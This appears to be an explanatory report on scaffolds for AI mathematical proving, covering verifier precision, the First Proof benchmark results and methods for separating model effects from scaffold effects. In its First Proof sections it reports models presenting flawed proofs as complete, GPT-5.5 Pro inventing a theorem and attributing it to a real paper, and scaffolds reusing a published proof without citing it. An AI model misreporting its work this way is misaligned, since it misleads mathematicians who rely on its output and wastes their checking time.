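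Both findings can be true. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and that the tests accept every correct program. At Iyengar's rates, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, but only about 3% of the strong model's are. A wrong program from the strong model is more likely to pass the tests, but the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs.

Scaffold builders therefore need to retest the filter whenever the base model changes. Iyengar studied 19 verifiers that give a score instead of a verdict. With a fixed passing score, 16 of them accepted wrong answers from a larger Llama model more often than from a smaller one. The pattern disappeared when Iyengar set the passing score separately for each model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. A judge that only accepts or rejects doesn't allow this adjustment.

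### Aletheia's run on the Erdős problems

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) give the best account of what gets past a filter on research mathematics, in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia on all 700 problems still listed as open in a public database of Erdős's questions. Aletheia's verifier made the first selection. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, then cut the list to 27 solutions, which specialists examined more closely.

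| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 | |
| Candidates that Aletheia kept | 212 | 30% |
| Candidates with a clear human verdict | 200 | 94% |
| Technically correct proofs | 63 | 31.5% |
| Proofs that answer the intended question | 13 | 21% |
| New results | 4 | 31% |

Of the 200 proofs the verifier accepted, 137 were fundamentally flawed, so its precision was 31.5%. If it rejected few correct proofs, about 22% of the runs that didn't find a correct proof ended with a wrong one that it had accepted. That is far higher than the 2% to 3% estimated above for a single judgment. The problems were harder and the models were different, but the loop may also be partly responsible, because a verifier that accepts 2.5% of wrong drafts has a 22% chance of accepting at least one wrong draft out of ten.

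No check of the reasoning could have prevented the second large loss. Fifty of the 63 technically correct proofs answered a question Erdős hadn't meant to ask, and many of these questions had trivial answers. Some statements contained errors from the website or from Erdős's own papers. More often, a term had several valid meanings and Aletheia, which had not received the website's conventions, used the wrong one.

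Only four of the 13 remaining results were new. Aletheia found existing solutions in the literature for five problems and rediscovered known solutions to four others. Two of the new results were complete solutions, and the other two each settled one part of a problem. Feng and colleagues judged that none of the four would make a research paper by itself. They had once counted nine new results, but the number fell as they and outside experts found earlier proofs. Checking the literature and the intended meaning of the problems took longer than checking the mathematics.

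Not all of these losses affect a mathematician who needs a lemma. An existing proof is as useful to them as a new one, as long as their paper cites it properly. The mathematician also knows what the statement should mean and can define its terms. For this use, 31.5% is more relevant than the four new results out of 700, although a lemma with an ambiguous term could still lose proofs at the next stage.

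Bolzano's run on about 3,800 open problems from papers is a second, less certain example. The system flagged 485 outputs as promising, and Zámečník and colleagues estimate, partly with the help of models, that 214 of them (44%) solved the problem. The share was 36% for the largest collection, which used GPT-5.5, and 62% for the two collections that used the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, but the collections also contained different problems. For one collection, the estimate counts only the four of 41 flagged outputs that the source papers' authors confirmed, so some of the other 37 may also be correct. Nobody systematically reviewed the outputs that the system hadn't flagged, so the number of correct proofs it missed is unknown.

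### When to return nothing

A filter can also reject every candidate. Whether this is better than returning the most promising one depends on the cost of a wrong proof. Suppose a correct proof earns 1, a wrong one costs c, and returning nothing scores 0. If the best candidate is correct with probability q, returning it is worth q − c(1 − q) on average. This is positive only if

q > c / (1 + c)

If there is no penalty for wrong proofs, the system should always return something. If the penalty for a wrong proof equals the reward for a correct one, the system should return a proof only when it is at least 50% likely to be correct. If the penalty is four times the reward, the threshold is 80%. On the harder lemma, a proof would be 8% likely to be correct after passing one check and 45% after passing two independent checks, both below 50%. After three, it would be 88% likely, which is above both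 thresholds. First Proof's October scale runs from −1 to 1, which creates a threshold of this kind, so it can be better to leave a problem blank, as Siege did with five.

A mathematician can estimate the threshold by comparing reading time with the time a correct proof would save. Suppose a correct proof would save 20 hours of work, and reading a candidate carefully enough to find an error takes four. Reading is worthwhile only if the proof has more than a 20% chance of being correct. At a precision of 8%, the mathematician would spend about 50 hours reading for each correct proof. At 45%, it would take about nine. The threshold is much higher if the mathematician could miss an error and publish a wrong proof.

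A test that counts only correct answers can make abstention look like a weakness. Aletheia solved roughly 46% of the PhD-level exercises with a precision of about 82%, so it returned wrong proofs for about 10% of them. If each correct proof earned one point and each wrong proof lost one, it would score about 36 points per 100 exercises. A system that solved 38% and returned wrong proofs for all the rest would score −24. The two systems would differ by about 60 points, compared with eight if only correct proofs counted. Feng and colleagues suspect that many researchers would accept a system that solves fewer problems if its proofs were more often right, because experts have little time for checking.

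A filter can lower the number of correct answers when there is only one attempt, because it can reject a correct answer without having another to replace it. In software data that Iyengar analyzed, an agent fixed 32.5% of issues with one unfiltered attempt, but only 25.1% when a model judge had to approve the fix. A strict filter became worthwhile only with four or more attempts. This comparison counted a wrong fix as no worse than no fix, and penalizing wrong fixes would have made the filter worthwhile with fewer attempts.

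To apply the threshold, a scaffold needs a realistic estimate of q. The estimate should take into account both the verifier's verdict and the number of earlier rejections, because a lemma is probably hard if the verifier has already rejected several proofs of it. In the mixed collection above, a proof that the verifier accepts on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being correct. If the verifier accepts a proof on the tenth attempt, after nine rejections, the chance is 23%. A scaffold that treats both acceptances alike will return too many wrong proofs of hard lemmas.

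Measuring the error rates requires proofs that someone has already judged correct or incorrect. Iyengar's method estimates the rates from a small labeled sample, then chooses how to divide a budget between attempts and checks. On new problems, the best version for each setting came within 0.65 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule, such as always using the most checks, fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting. For research lemmas, experts would have to read and label a few dozen proofs, including some that the filter rejected, which are needed to estimate how many correct proofs it discards.

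## The First Proof tests: the same models with and without scaffolds

In First Proof's tests of June and October 2026, the organizers ran an OpenAI model both alone and inside scaffolds on the same ten problems, and experts graded every returned proof. The results are the most direct evidence available on how scaffolds affect a model's ability to prove research lemmas, but the evidence is limited because each test had only ten problems.

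### How First Proof runs a test

Each problem comes from unpublished work and has a known human proof. The contributors agree not to discuss it with any AI system beforehand unless the provider keeps no data. According to Gilbert's *First Proof, Second Proof*, the June batch had about 20 candidate questions. The contributors tried theirs on several models, including GPT-5.5 at its two highest reasoning settings, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit. None of these models solved any of the ten problems the organizers chose. The screening left out the stronger GPT-5.5 Pro because OpenAI did not offer it without data retention.

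The organizers run every system on their own cloud servers. A system receives the ten problems, gets no human help, and has 24 hours to return its solutions as typeset documents. Scaffolds may call only models that the public can use, and First Proof publishes the scaffolds' code and logs afterwards.

Two or three specialists then read each solution without knowing which system produced it. In June they chose among four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, or reject. The editors combined the reports into one decision, and the first two verdicts counted as a pass. A mathematical gap counted as minor only if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it without anyone needing to check the fix. Abouzaid and colleagues also told the referees not to rate a correct, comprehensible solution below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. A pass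 therefore means the mathematics is right or very nearly right, but some solutions that passed were far from publishable.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given First Proof unrestricted donations. The organizers say that this money does not pay the editors or the board.

### The open experiment in February

The first batch had few of these controls. Abouzaid and colleagues posted ten questions, kept the answers encrypted for about a week, and let anyone try. They did not check whether people had helped the AI systems, and did not grade the submissions. Participants discussed the proofs in an online forum and reached an informal consensus on some of them.

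The organizers' own trials of public models provided a baseline. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. The companies' internal systems did better. OpenAI used a model still in training, with some human involvement. The company believed that at least five of its proofs, and later six, were probably correct, though mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of the six. Google DeepMind's Aletheia got four or five right, depending on the version.

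The gap between two and about five can't be attributed to scaffolding, because the companies also had newer models, larger budgets and, in OpenAI's case, people interacting with the model. These differences led the organizers to run the later tests themselves.

### June: GPT-5.5 Pro alone and inside two scaffolds

The June batch had four entrants. OpenAI entered GPT-5.5 Pro without a scaffold, at its highest reasoning setting and with a prompt OpenAI supplied. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) built a scaffold, the Moonshot Harness, on the same model. ProofCouncil, from a team based mainly at ETH Zurich, relied mostly on GPT-5.5 Pro. Momus, by Sanjeev Arora and Liam Fowl of Princeton, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

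The editors made these decisions:

| Problem | GPT-5.5 Pro alone | UCLA scaffold | ProofCouncil | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2. Möbius bands | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3. Weighted sums | Reject | Reject | Minor | Reject |
| 4. Maps of rectangles | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5. Stochastic equation | Reject | Reject | Flawless | Reject |
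| 6. Tree lattices | Flawless | Flawless | No output | Reject |
| 7. Matchings | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
| 8. Matroids | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9. Hilbert series | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |
| Passed | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Cost | $117 | $4,799 | $3,186 | $1,014 |

The UCLA scaffold passed the same five problems as the model alone and cost 41 times as much. Those five problems cost $1,965 with the scaffold and $57 without it. The scaffold's only improvement was on the matroid problem, where the result went from a rejection to major revisions, and it did worse on problems 7 and 10.

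ProofCouncil solved two problems that the plain model had failed to solve. It uses Schmitt and colleagues' author-critic loop and can consult a "council" of other models when it gets stuck, as Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes.

ProofCouncil cost between $36 and $86 per problem on the four problems that both systems passed, because the critic accepted a proof early in the loop. It cost between $313 and $951 per problem on the five that the plain model failed. The plain model cost between $8 and $16 on every problem.

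Running the plain model first, and ProofCouncil only on the problems it failed, would have cost $3,087 on the June problems. This is just $99 less than running ProofCouncil on everything, because ProofCouncil was already fairly cheap on the easy problems. Someone would also have had to recognize the plain model's five failures.

ProofCouncil's score could reasonably be six or seven. On problem 6, OpenAI's servers kept returning errors past the scaffold's time limit, and ProofCouncil produced no answer. The plain model solved the problem on a separate retry, which ProofCouncil didn't get. Abouzaid and colleagues thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would otherwise have earned a "flawless", since it had done at least as well as GPT-5.5 Pro on every other problem. First Proof later announced that ProofCouncil's nine correct answers in October were two more than in June, which implies a June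 score of seven. Six is the right score for the system as it ran. For judging the design, dropping problem 6 from both records seems fairest, which leaves ProofCouncil with six out of nine and the plain model with four.

According to the editorial decisions, Momus passed only problem 7, where all four systems found a counterexample. Some news reports give a different count. Momus's developers reported that at least four calls showed signs of a timeout or a timing fault that corrupted the run. Momus tried to prove the opposite of the true answer on two problems.

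There was no graded run of Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, so Momus's score does not isolate the effect of the scaffold. Gemini's zero out of ten in the screening is not a fair baseline, because those runs were limited to 30 minutes and the organizers picked problems that it had failed.

### October: GPT-6 Astra alone and inside two scaffolds

The October batch tested five systems. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models each one used. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports the number of correct answers and the use of web search.

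| System | Models | Web search | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 7 |
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and its Pro version, plus two Claude models (Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5) and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 9 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Yes | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | No | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra alone cost $36 and ProofCouncil cost $1,888. Both cost less and solved more than in June. GPT-6 Astra alone also solved more problems than ProofCouncil had in June (or as many, if ProofCouncil gets credit for problem 6), at about 1% of ProofCouncil's June cost. This comparison is rough because the two sets of problems were different, but it suggests that four months of progress in the base model improved results about as much as an expensive scaffold did.

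MerLean, a scaffold by another academic team, used GPT-6 Astra and solved three fewer problems than the model did alone, so adding a scaffold doesn't guarantee a higher score, even for a strong model. The published scores don't show whether MerLean failed to find proofs, damaged good ones while revising them, or picked the wrong candidates.

Siege, which Anthropic publishes as a plug-in for Claude, submitted nothing on problems 3, 4, 8, 9 and 10. Humanize ran on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The run cost about $2,000, and every solution Humanize submitted had major errors. Reviewers judged Humanize generally weaker than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. Neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor Kimi K3 was tested without a scaffold, so the test can't show how much the model and the scaffold each contributed to these two systems' results. Kimi K3 is probably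 the main reason Humanize solved no problems, but MerLean's result is a reason not to assume so.

The October referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Since a wrong proof could score below a blank, the number of correct answers is no longer enough to compare systems. If a right answer scored 1, a blank 0 and a wrong answer −1, a system with four right and six wrong would total −2, while Siege, with three right, two wrong and five blank, would total +1.

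### The price of an extra solved problem

On average GPT-6 Astra alone cost about $5 per correct proof in October, and ProofCouncil cost about $210. For someone deciding whether to use the scaffold, the more relevant figure is what each additional correct proof cost:

($1,888 − $36) / (9 − 7) = $926

The same calculation for June gives $3,069 per additional pass, because ProofCouncil's official lead was only one problem. Dropping problem 6 from both records raises the lead to two problems and lowers the figure to $1,540. The UCLA scaffold has no such figure because it cost an additional $4,682 and produced no additional passes.

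A price of $926 can still be low compared with the cost of mathematicians' time. The contributors of the stochastic equation problem in the June batch spent four to five weeks on it, and they needed some people who had the idea for the proof and others who knew how to prove the estimates. ProofCouncil's proof cost $313. But nobody can tell in advance which problems a scaffold will solve, and ProofCouncil spent 61% of its June budget on three problems that it failed.

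The price also leaves out the cost of checking. About 30 referees spent two days in June checking 39 solutions, or roughly a day and a half of expert time per solution. At academic salaries, that time would usually cost more than the plain model's bill for the whole batch. Harvard FAS reports that Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organizers, named the difficulty of checking as one of the main findings.

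### Whether the lead could be chance

First Proof ran each system once, and a second run could have gone differently. If a system has an 80% chance of solving each of ten problems, two runs of it would differ by two or more problems 39% of the time. The figure is lower if most problems are either nearly certain to be solved or nearly hopeless, but a two-problem lead is still weak evidence that one system is better.

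A better test uses the fact that both systems faced the same problems. In October the outcomes for GPT-6 Astra alone and ProofCouncil were:

| | ProofCouncil correct | ProofCouncil not correct |
|---|---|---|
| Astra alone correct | 6 | 1 |
| Astra alone not correct | 3 | 0 |

The six problems that both solved contain no information about which system is better. Only the other four do. ProofCouncil alone solved the problems called flow entropy, Tyurin mirrors and Darcy minimax, and plain Astra alone solved geodesic boundaries. If the systems were equally good, each of these four would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance that ProofCouncil would win at least three is

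(4 + 1) / 2⁴ = 5/16, or 31%

The chance that either system would win at least three is twice that, or 62.5%. This calculation is McNemar's exact test, and researchers usually look for a figure below 5%.

The June results are no stronger. Without problem 6, ProofCouncil won both problems on which the two systems differed, which gives a two-sided p-value of 50%. The two batches together give five wins to one and a p-value of 22%. This is more suggestive, but it combines different base models and different versions of the scaffold.

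No scaffold could have shown a statistically significant lead over plain Astra in October. Astra left only three problems unsolved, so even a perfect scaffold would have solved only three more, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.25. If a scaffold keeps gaining 30% of problems and losing 10% relative to the plain model, as ProofCouncil did, a test would need roughly 75 to 80 problems, or about eight batches, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

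Chance could also explain MerLean's deficit. Only ProofCouncil solved flow entropy or Tyurin mirrors, so MerLean could have solved at most one of the three problems that Astra missed, Darcy minimax. On the problems that only one of the two systems solved, Astra therefore beat MerLean either three to nil or four to one, with two-sided p-values of 25% and 37.5% respectively.

Grading adds more noise. Astra's score on the geodesic boundaries problem was 0.67, an average over two or three referees, and the threshold was 0.5. If one referee had been harsher, ProofCouncil's net gain could have been three problems instead of two.

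A gain that isn't statistically significant can still be real, and some further evidence suggests that this one is. The UCLA team ran its later scaffold, Ansatz, on the October problems with GPT-6 Astra as both workers and verifier. Its own verifier accepted proofs of nine problems, the same nine that ProofCouncil solved, including all three that plain Astra missed. Ansatz never finished the geodesic boundaries problem, despite using about 83 million tokens over about nine hours. No expert has graded these proofs, and the team let two of the runs continue past their original time limit. Still, it would be a notable coincidence for two different scaffolds to add the same three problems if scaffolding made no difference.

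### What else differed besides the scaffold

In June, ProofCouncil made limited use of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 alongside GPT-5.5 Pro. The October comparison is less clean, because ProofCouncil also called GPT-6 Astra Pro, whereas the plain run used GPT-6 Astra. Some of ProofCouncil's lead may therefore come from Astra Pro, in addition to any help from Anthropic's and Google's models. The UCLA scaffold gives the cleanest comparison in either batch because it used the same model as the plain run, and it did no better than that run.

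The budgets also differed greatly. In June, GPT-5.5 Pro alone produced about 0.5 million output tokens, while ProofCouncil produced 19 million and the UCLA scaffold 20 million. ProofCouncil's October budget would have covered about 50 plain calls per problem. How much those calls would have achieved depends on how hard the missed problems were for the model. If plain Astra had a 5% chance per call of proving each of the three problems it missed, 50 calls would have a 92% chance of including a correct proof of any given one, though someone would still have to find it. If its chance per call were one in a thousand, that figure would be 5%.

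However, a large budget was not enough by itself. The UCLA scaffold spent more than ProofCouncil but passed fewer problems. Both took about 23 of the permitted 24 hours, so more time might have helped either.

The screening probably makes scaffolds look more useful than they are on everyday lemmas. For June, the organizers kept only problems that several strong models had failed in a single call. On an unscreened set, the plain model would solve more problems, so a scaffold could add less.

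Plain OpenAI models and ProofCouncil both improved between the batches, but this change is even harder to interpret because the base models, the problems, the grading scale and ProofCouncil itself all changed. Comparisons within each batch are more reliable than the trend between them. Separating the effects of the model and the scaffold would require a test that varies each independently.

### Which faults the scaffolds repaired

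The June referee reports say more about scaffolding than the totals do, because they describe how each system failed on the same problem.

ProofCouncil's clearest gain was on problem 5, on whether a certain random process can settle into more than one long-run distribution. GPT-5.5 Pro presented its proof as complete, but at the key step it cited a theorem as holding for every starting point, when the theorem covers only almost every one. Closing that gap was the main difficulty of the problem, and the referees said a non-specialist would have trouble finding the mistake. ProofCouncil proved the missing estimate with a recent tool, the stochastic sewing lemma. Its argument was new, and one intermediate result was stronger than the contributors' own. All three referees called the proof essentially flawless.

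Problem 3 concerns a weighted average of independent yes-or-no events, each with probability p, and asks for which p the average is at least p with probability at least p. GPT-5.5 Pro based its answer on two lemmas that its cited sources don't contain. The UCLA scaffold spent more than GPT-5.5 Pro, its base model, but submitted an argument with much the same two lemmas, and the referees found a counterexample to one of them.

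ProofCouncil avoided those lemmas and proved less. It showed that the inequality holds when p is 1/k for a whole number k, or 2/k when k is at least 6, and that it fails for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. Neither this result nor the contributors' solution settles every value of p. The referees thought the 2/k case was new and recommended minor revisions. But ProofCouncil missed what the contributors regard as the main idea, a link to a conjecture of Manickam, Miklós and Singhi that would have let it settle all sufficiently small p.

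Some improvements don't appear in the pass counts. On problem 4, Larry Guth's question about maps between rectangles, both GPT-5.5 Pro and ProofCouncil received a rejection. GPT-5.5 Pro invented a theorem equivalent to the problem, attributed it to an earlier paper by Guth, and deduced the answer from it, which would only waste a mathematician's time. ProofCouncil made real progress beyond the literature that a mathematician could build on, and stated clearly that its proof was incomplete. The prompt may have contributed to the difference, since it told GPT-5.5 Pro to "not return until a complete proof is achieved."

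On problem 10, both systems' solutions needed major revisions. GPT-5.5 Pro left its central lemmas unproved. One referee thought ProofCouncil's approach was correct, but that an expert would need two days to a week to repair the write-up.

Scaffolding helped less with missing steps that look like standard facts. On the matroid problem, GPT-5.5 Pro covered the crucial step with a vague paragraph about standard arguments. ProofCouncil stated the step as a precise claim, but supported it with one citation that proves only a special case and another that is irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a long time working out how one might prove it. The UCLA scaffold got further than either, though two of its lemmas still had major gaps.

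The citations improved somewhat. In June the referees found citation problems in six of ProofCouncil's nine submissions and in at least eight of GPT-5.5 Pro's ten. In October they judged the citations adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's solutions and four of plain Astra's.

On the Möbius band problem, by contrast, ProofCouncil and the UCLA scaffold both followed Richard Schwartz's earlier proof closely enough to reuse its labels, and neither cited the paper. GPT-5.5 Pro without a scaffold did cite it, but didn't disclose how much of the proof came from it. The referees noted that ProofCouncil's omission would probably have led to immediate rejection at a journal.

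The scaffolds did not reliably improve the writing. The referees preferred ProofCouncil's answer on problem 9 to the other three and praised its solution to problem 7. On problem 1, however, they thought plain GPT-5.5 Pro wrote the clearest solution, and they found the UCLA scaffold's version so pedantic that it was hard to follow. In October, about a third of ProofCouncil's solutions still received a negative average score for exposition.

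## Separating the model's share from the scaffold's

First Proof did not vary the model and the scaffold independently, so its scores can't show how much of each system's performance comes from its model. Software-agent researchers have run larger experiments on this question, some with ten models and hundreds of tasks. Their tasks are mostly coding, office work and web research, so the effect sizes may be different for lemmas, but the same methods and pitfalls apply.

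### What different experiments can show

The weakest useful design runs one model in several scaffolds on the same tasks. It measures the scaffold's effect for that model only. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used this design to check whether its own general-purpose scaffolds lead it to underestimate the models it tests. METR estimates each model's time horizon, roughly how long humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. For Anthropic's Opus 4.5, METR compared Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. For GPT-5, it compared OpenAI's Codex with Triframe, which uses several model calls to propose and rate possible actions before carrying one out.

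Neither difference was statistically significant. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in 14.5%. Preliminary tests suggested that METR had given each model the better of its two scaffolds, so the result is weak evidence of how a badly chosen scaffold would have done.

Running several models in one scaffold ranks the models, but the ranking may hold only for that scaffold. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in four scaffolds. On 63 command-line tasks from a benchmark called Terminal-Bench 4, two of the models solved these numbers of tasks:

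| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| PI | 19 | 38 |

Claude would lead GPT-6 Astra by 8 points on a leaderboard that used only OpenHands, but trail it by 30 on one that used only PI. Part of the explanation is that PI sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 runs across two of the benchmarks hung on a command that never returned. GPT-6 Astra sets its own limits on most commands, which probably protected it.

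A full grid, with every model in every scaffold, can reveal such reversals. The smallest grid is two by two, which Zhang and colleagues recommend as the minimum for any claim about what a model or a scaffold contributes. Suppose an old and a new model each take a test alone and inside the same scaffold:

| | Plain | Scaffolded | Scaffold effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30 | 50 | +20 |
| New model | 55 | 65 | +10 |
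| Gain from the new model | +25 | +15 | |

The scaffold raises the old model's score by 20 points and the new model's by 10, so there is no single scaffold effect. Moving from the old model without the scaffold to the new model with it adds 35 points, and how that gain is split between model and scaffold depends on which change comes first. If the scaffold comes first, it contributes 20 points and the new model 15. If the new model comes first, it contributes 25 points and the scaffold 10. Averaging over both orders gives the model (25 + 15)/2 = 20 points and the scaffold (20 + 10)/2 = 15.

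This average, known as the Shapley value, doesn't favor either order, and the model's and scaffold's shares always add up to the whole gain. It is still a convention, and adding the scaffold to either of these models won't raise the score by 15 points. If a company publishes only the scores of 30 and 65, readers can't split the gain.

For larger grids, researchers usually write the score of model m in scaffold s as

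score = μ + α_m + β_s + γ_ms + ε

Here μ is the average over the whole grid, α_m is the model's average minus μ, and β_s is the scaffold's average minus μ. The interaction, γ_ms, is the difference between the pair's average score and μ + α_m + β_s, and ε is the variation between repeated runs. In the example, μ is 50, the new model averages 10 points above it, and the scaffolded scores average 7.5 points above it. Without an interaction, the new model in the scaffold would score 67.5, but it scores 65, so its γ is −2.5.

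All four interaction terms in the example have this size, and together they account for only 4% of the variance in the grid, yet the scaffold helps one model twice as much as the other. So even when the interaction share is small, a scaffold effect may not carry over to the next model. Some of the interaction comes from measuring gains in percentage points, since a model at 55% has less room to improve than one at 30%. The scaffold eliminates 29% of the old model's failures and 22% of the new model's, so the two effects are closer by that measure but still differ.

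With one run per cell, γ and ε are impossible to tell apart. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) avoided this problem by running each combination of five open-weight models and five scaffolds three times on 107 medical tasks. The scaffold and the interaction together accounted for about a quarter of the variance in scores.

A grid compares whole scaffolds, so to find out which parts of a scaffold matter, researchers remove one component at a time. Wang and colleagues built a small scaffold for this, with separate switches for summarizing old material, keeping a written plan and showing the model all its tools at once. They point out that the test is informative only if the component would otherwise be used. For example, switching off summaries changes nothing in runs that never fill the model's context window.

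Removing a component can also understate its contribution when another component overlaps with it. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code in one test and the shell in another. Each time, Claude Opus 5's score on 45 hard software problems changed by at most one problem. The shell and the editing tools can probably do most of each other's work, and removing both would probably lower the score sharply. Removal can also overstate contributions. When Ansatz's developers removed or replaced four of its parts one at a time, the losses added up to 13 problems on a test with only ten. Components that depend on each other each get credit for the same successes, so adding up the losses doesn't show how much each one contributed.

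None of these designs shows whether a scaffold uses its budget well or just has a bigger one. To find out, researchers plot each system's score against its budget and compare the curves at equal budgets. Buchanan, Linderman and Re found in *Benchmarks as Software* that moving OpenAI's models from Codex to a general-purpose scaffold called Terminus-2 lowered their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget per task closed the gap. The models could do the work in either scaffold but needed longer in Terminus-2, and a comparison at a single budget would not have shown this.

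Budget curves can lead to different conclusions depending on whether the budget is measured in tokens, dollars or hours, and a fair curve for repeated plain calls has to include a filter. To avoid new runs at each budget, researchers sometimes reuse finished runs and count those that hadn't ended by a given point as failures, as METR did. This ignores how the model might have worked differently if it had been told its budget was smaller.

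### Why the estimates range from nothing to 39 points

Published estimates of the scaffold effect disagree widely. *How good is your harness?* statistically separates the model's contribution from the scaffold's on Terminal-Bench 2.0, another set of command-line tasks. It concludes that picking the best scaffold gains about as much as picking the best model, and that some scaffolds suit some models better than others. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model in both Terminus-2 and its developer's own scaffold. After they adjusted for benchmark difficulty, the range of the model effects was 5.2 times that of the scaffold effects.

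Both results can be right, because such comparisons depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers include. The eight models in Shi and colleagues' study ranged from GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model, to Claude Opus 4.6, so large differences between models were almost guaranteed. Zhang and colleagues instead took three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard and ran them in a deliberately bare scaffold and two increasingly complete ones. On 100 software issues, the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models.

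That ratio would be smaller if the set included a weaker model or left out the bare scaffold. Going from the barest scaffold to the fullest raised the three models' scores by 8.5 to 13 points, which is more informative than the ratio. The order of the models also reversed in six of nine comparisons. However, the models were never more than five points apart in any scaffold, and each cell had only two runs, so some of the reversals may be due to chance.

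Many of the largest gaps between scaffolds arise because a particular model works badly with a particular scaffold. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office and software tasks. For nine of the models, the best and worst scaffolds were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points, with scores of 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. Goose did reasonably well with the other models, and the additive part of the formula predicts about 50 for this pair, so the interaction is about −24 points. In the runs that Yao and colleagues examined closely, Qwen had trouble choosing the right tool and sometimes didn't resume the work after correcting a failed call.

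Liu and Han found a similar case in which OpenCode, with the same Qwen model, scored 8 to 9 points below two other scaffolds on 445 software issues. OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue when a response hits the length limit. 34 of its runs ended that way, and nearly all of them failed. But with a DeepSeek model on a smaller set of harder issues, OpenCode scored 14 points above one of those scaffolds.

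Sometimes a scaffold scores poorly because of how it is connected to the benchmark. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites the benchmark Claw-SWE-Bench, where the choice of scaffold moved scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. Liu and Han note that one of the benchmark's scaffolds scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. Such faults matter to anyone who uses the pairing as it is, but they are weak evidence of how good the scaffold's design is, since a few lines of code might fix them.

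The effect of a scaffold's tools can be mistaken for the effect of its structure. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in a ReAct loop and 84% in a scaffold with separate planning, acting and rating roles. GPT-5.5's scores differed by at most 6 points across the three scaffolds. In a preregistered analysis, a formal test clearly rejected the hypothesis that scaffolds affect all five models equally.

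The 28-point gap for Opus excludes runs that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's interface. Counting them as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The ReAct loop also had different tools from the other two scaffolds. It had a web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. In Starace's statistical model, the two scaffolds with identical tools improved Opus's results by almost the same amount, as one would expect if the tools mattered more than the structure. However, both scaffolds also plan before acting.

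Many of the smaller gaps are due to chance, whose effect Liu and Han measured by rerunning systems with nothing changed. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 hardest issues, a rerun typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks. Changing the scaffold also typically changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%. With one DeepSeek model on the larger set, the three scaffolds finished the first run within 0.2 points of each other. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, which was statistically significant for that run alone but not when Liu and Han combined the two runs.

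The gap between the best and worst of many scaffolds tends to overstate the scaffold's effect, because random error widens it. If seven equally good scaffolds each had a typical random error of 1.5 points, the best would still beat the worst by about four points on average. Harness-Bench ran each combination of model and scaffold once, so some of its 5.0-to-9.5-point gaps are probably noise. They aren't all noise, since one scaffold, Nanobot, came last with six of the ten models. But choosing a separate scaffold for each model based on this kind of evidence changed mean scores on held-out tasks by at most 0.14 points compared with one shared scaffold. The share of tasks completed in full rose by about 2.6 points, so the match between model and scaffold seems to matter more when partial credit doesn't count.

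A scaffold can also affect token use much more than the pass rate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared the scaffolds Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 command-line tasks, using two models. The same model's pass rate differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, too little to distinguish from chance in most cases. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

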